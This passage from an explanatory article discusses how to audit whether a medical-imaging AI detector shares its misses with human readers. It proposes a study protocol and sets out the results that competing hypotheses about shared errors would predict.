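They suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance rate, and treat the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. The smaller audits rarely pass because chance predicts 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases, but the interval falls entirely below the limit only if there are 2 or fewer.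 Nearly all the other audits would be inconclusive rather than failures.

The limit of 1.2 also seems too strict at any sample size, because variation in difficulty alone can triple the overlap. A hospital would do better to set a minimum for the share of its clinicians' serious misses that the model must catch. The audit counts every kind of wrong answer, so a hospital interested in missed disease would need to analyse the positive cases separately.

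### A compact protocol

1. Take every person screened at several clinics over a fixed period, and follow them through at least one full screening interval.
2. Verify all flagged cases and a random sample of unflagged ones, using graders who do not know either party's verdict.
3. Register the definition of a miss, the severity scale, the strata and the margin for "similar" before the readings begin.
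4. Set the detector's threshold on separate cases from the same machines, to match the readers' average miss rate.
5. Have at least three readers judge the current images alone, without the detector's output, and repeat some of the cases after six weeks or more.
6. Include at least 1,000 positive cases, and more if simulation shows that the intervals would be too wide.
7. Publish the four counts for every pair, by stratum and severity, at several thresholds.
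8. Edit a subset of the images, for example by smoothing a tumour's edge, and record whose verdicts change.

The three positions on shared misses predict different results:

| | Both miss the same cases because those cases are hard | They miss different cases | Overlap is weak evidence about mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's overlap with readers | Similar to the readers' overlap with one another | Clearly lower | Either |
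| Pooled odds ratio for detector and reader | Well above 1 before stratifying, much closer to 1 afterwards | Near or below 1 even before stratifying | Either |
| Cancers a reader misses both times | The detector misses most of them | The detector finds many of them | Either |
| Edited images | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Detectors with similar overlap respond differently to the same edit |

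The first and third positions could both be right. The answer may also vary by finding, with, for example, high overlap for small masses and low overlap for calcium specks. If the margin for "similar" is 0.1 on the kappa scale and the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.05, the study has not settled the question, and the researchers need to include more cancer cases.
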